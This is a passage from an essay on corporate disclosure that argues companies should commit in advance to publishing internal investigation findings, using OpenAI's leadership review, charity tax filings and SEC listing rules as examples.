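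If all 100 companies had promised to publish before their reviews began, readers wouldn't have to guess what the reviews found. Real companies behave less neatly than these invented numbers suggest, but the example shows why a decision made after the review tells readers little. Legal caution can be a good reason not to publish, but a company with something to hide can also cite it.

Promising early on to publish the findings can also improve the review. Reviewers have more reason to check their findings if they know outsiders will read them. Similarly, litigation committees seem to be tougher where judges scrutinise their work. Witnesses can decide what to say knowing what may become public. The executive can object to the plan, but any objections he raises at that stage can't be tailored to the findings.

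The company's promise to publish has to be specific, because "We will share what we can" doesn't commit it to publishing anything. The company could instead promise to publish the certified summary within 30 days of the final findings, with delays only for a court order, a criminal investigation or a threat to a witness. The outsider who chose the reviewer could decide whether an exception applies. If none does, the reviewer would release the summary on the agreed date, so the company couldn't block publication by doing nothing.

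A commitment to report also has to bind more than one person. Emmett Shear's promise of a full report lapsed when he lost his job as OpenAI's chief executive. A board resolution and an engagement letter would have been harder to abandon, though a new board could still have tried to change them.

### Charities and listed companies

OpenAI's nonprofit is accountable to more people than a private company's board is, but it doesn't have to publish internal reviews. US charities file a public annual tax return, Form 990, which covers executives' pay, certain dealings with insiders, and whether the charity has a conflict-of-interest policy. A charity could complete the form correctly without describing what an investigation found about its chief executive.

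State attorneys general can demand more, because they are responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. They can ask for records and question people, but privilege limits them as it limited the IRS. The stronger argument for publication is that a charity holds its assets for a public purpose, so it has a weaker claim than a family business to keep serious doubts about its leader private.

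If OpenAI listed its shares, it would have additional disclosure duties. SEC rules require a listed company to disclose transactions of more than $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, which could include OpenAI's deals with companies Altman partly owns. OpenAI would also have to report a chief executive's departure within four business days. If a director resigned over a disagreement about how the company is run, it would have to describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. That rule might have given the directors who left OpenAI's board in November 2023 a way to make their reasons public.

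No SEC rule generally requires a company to publish an internal review. But a company selling shares must not mislead investors by leaving out important facts. If OpenAI told investors that an independent review had supported Altman, it might also have to explain what the review did not decide. Whether a 2024 review still matters enough to mention would depend on circumstances such as new allegations or how heavily the company relies on Altman.

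OpenAI postponed its stock market listing in September 2026. Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian article that cites Reuters, reports that Greg Brockman later told a Wall Street Journal conference he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027. OpenAI's draft registration statement is still confidential, but the company must make it public at least 15 days before it starts promoting the shares to investors. If the statement mentions the WilmerHale review, the SEC's staff can ask what the lawyers found, and OpenAI's current directors may have no report to check the answer against.
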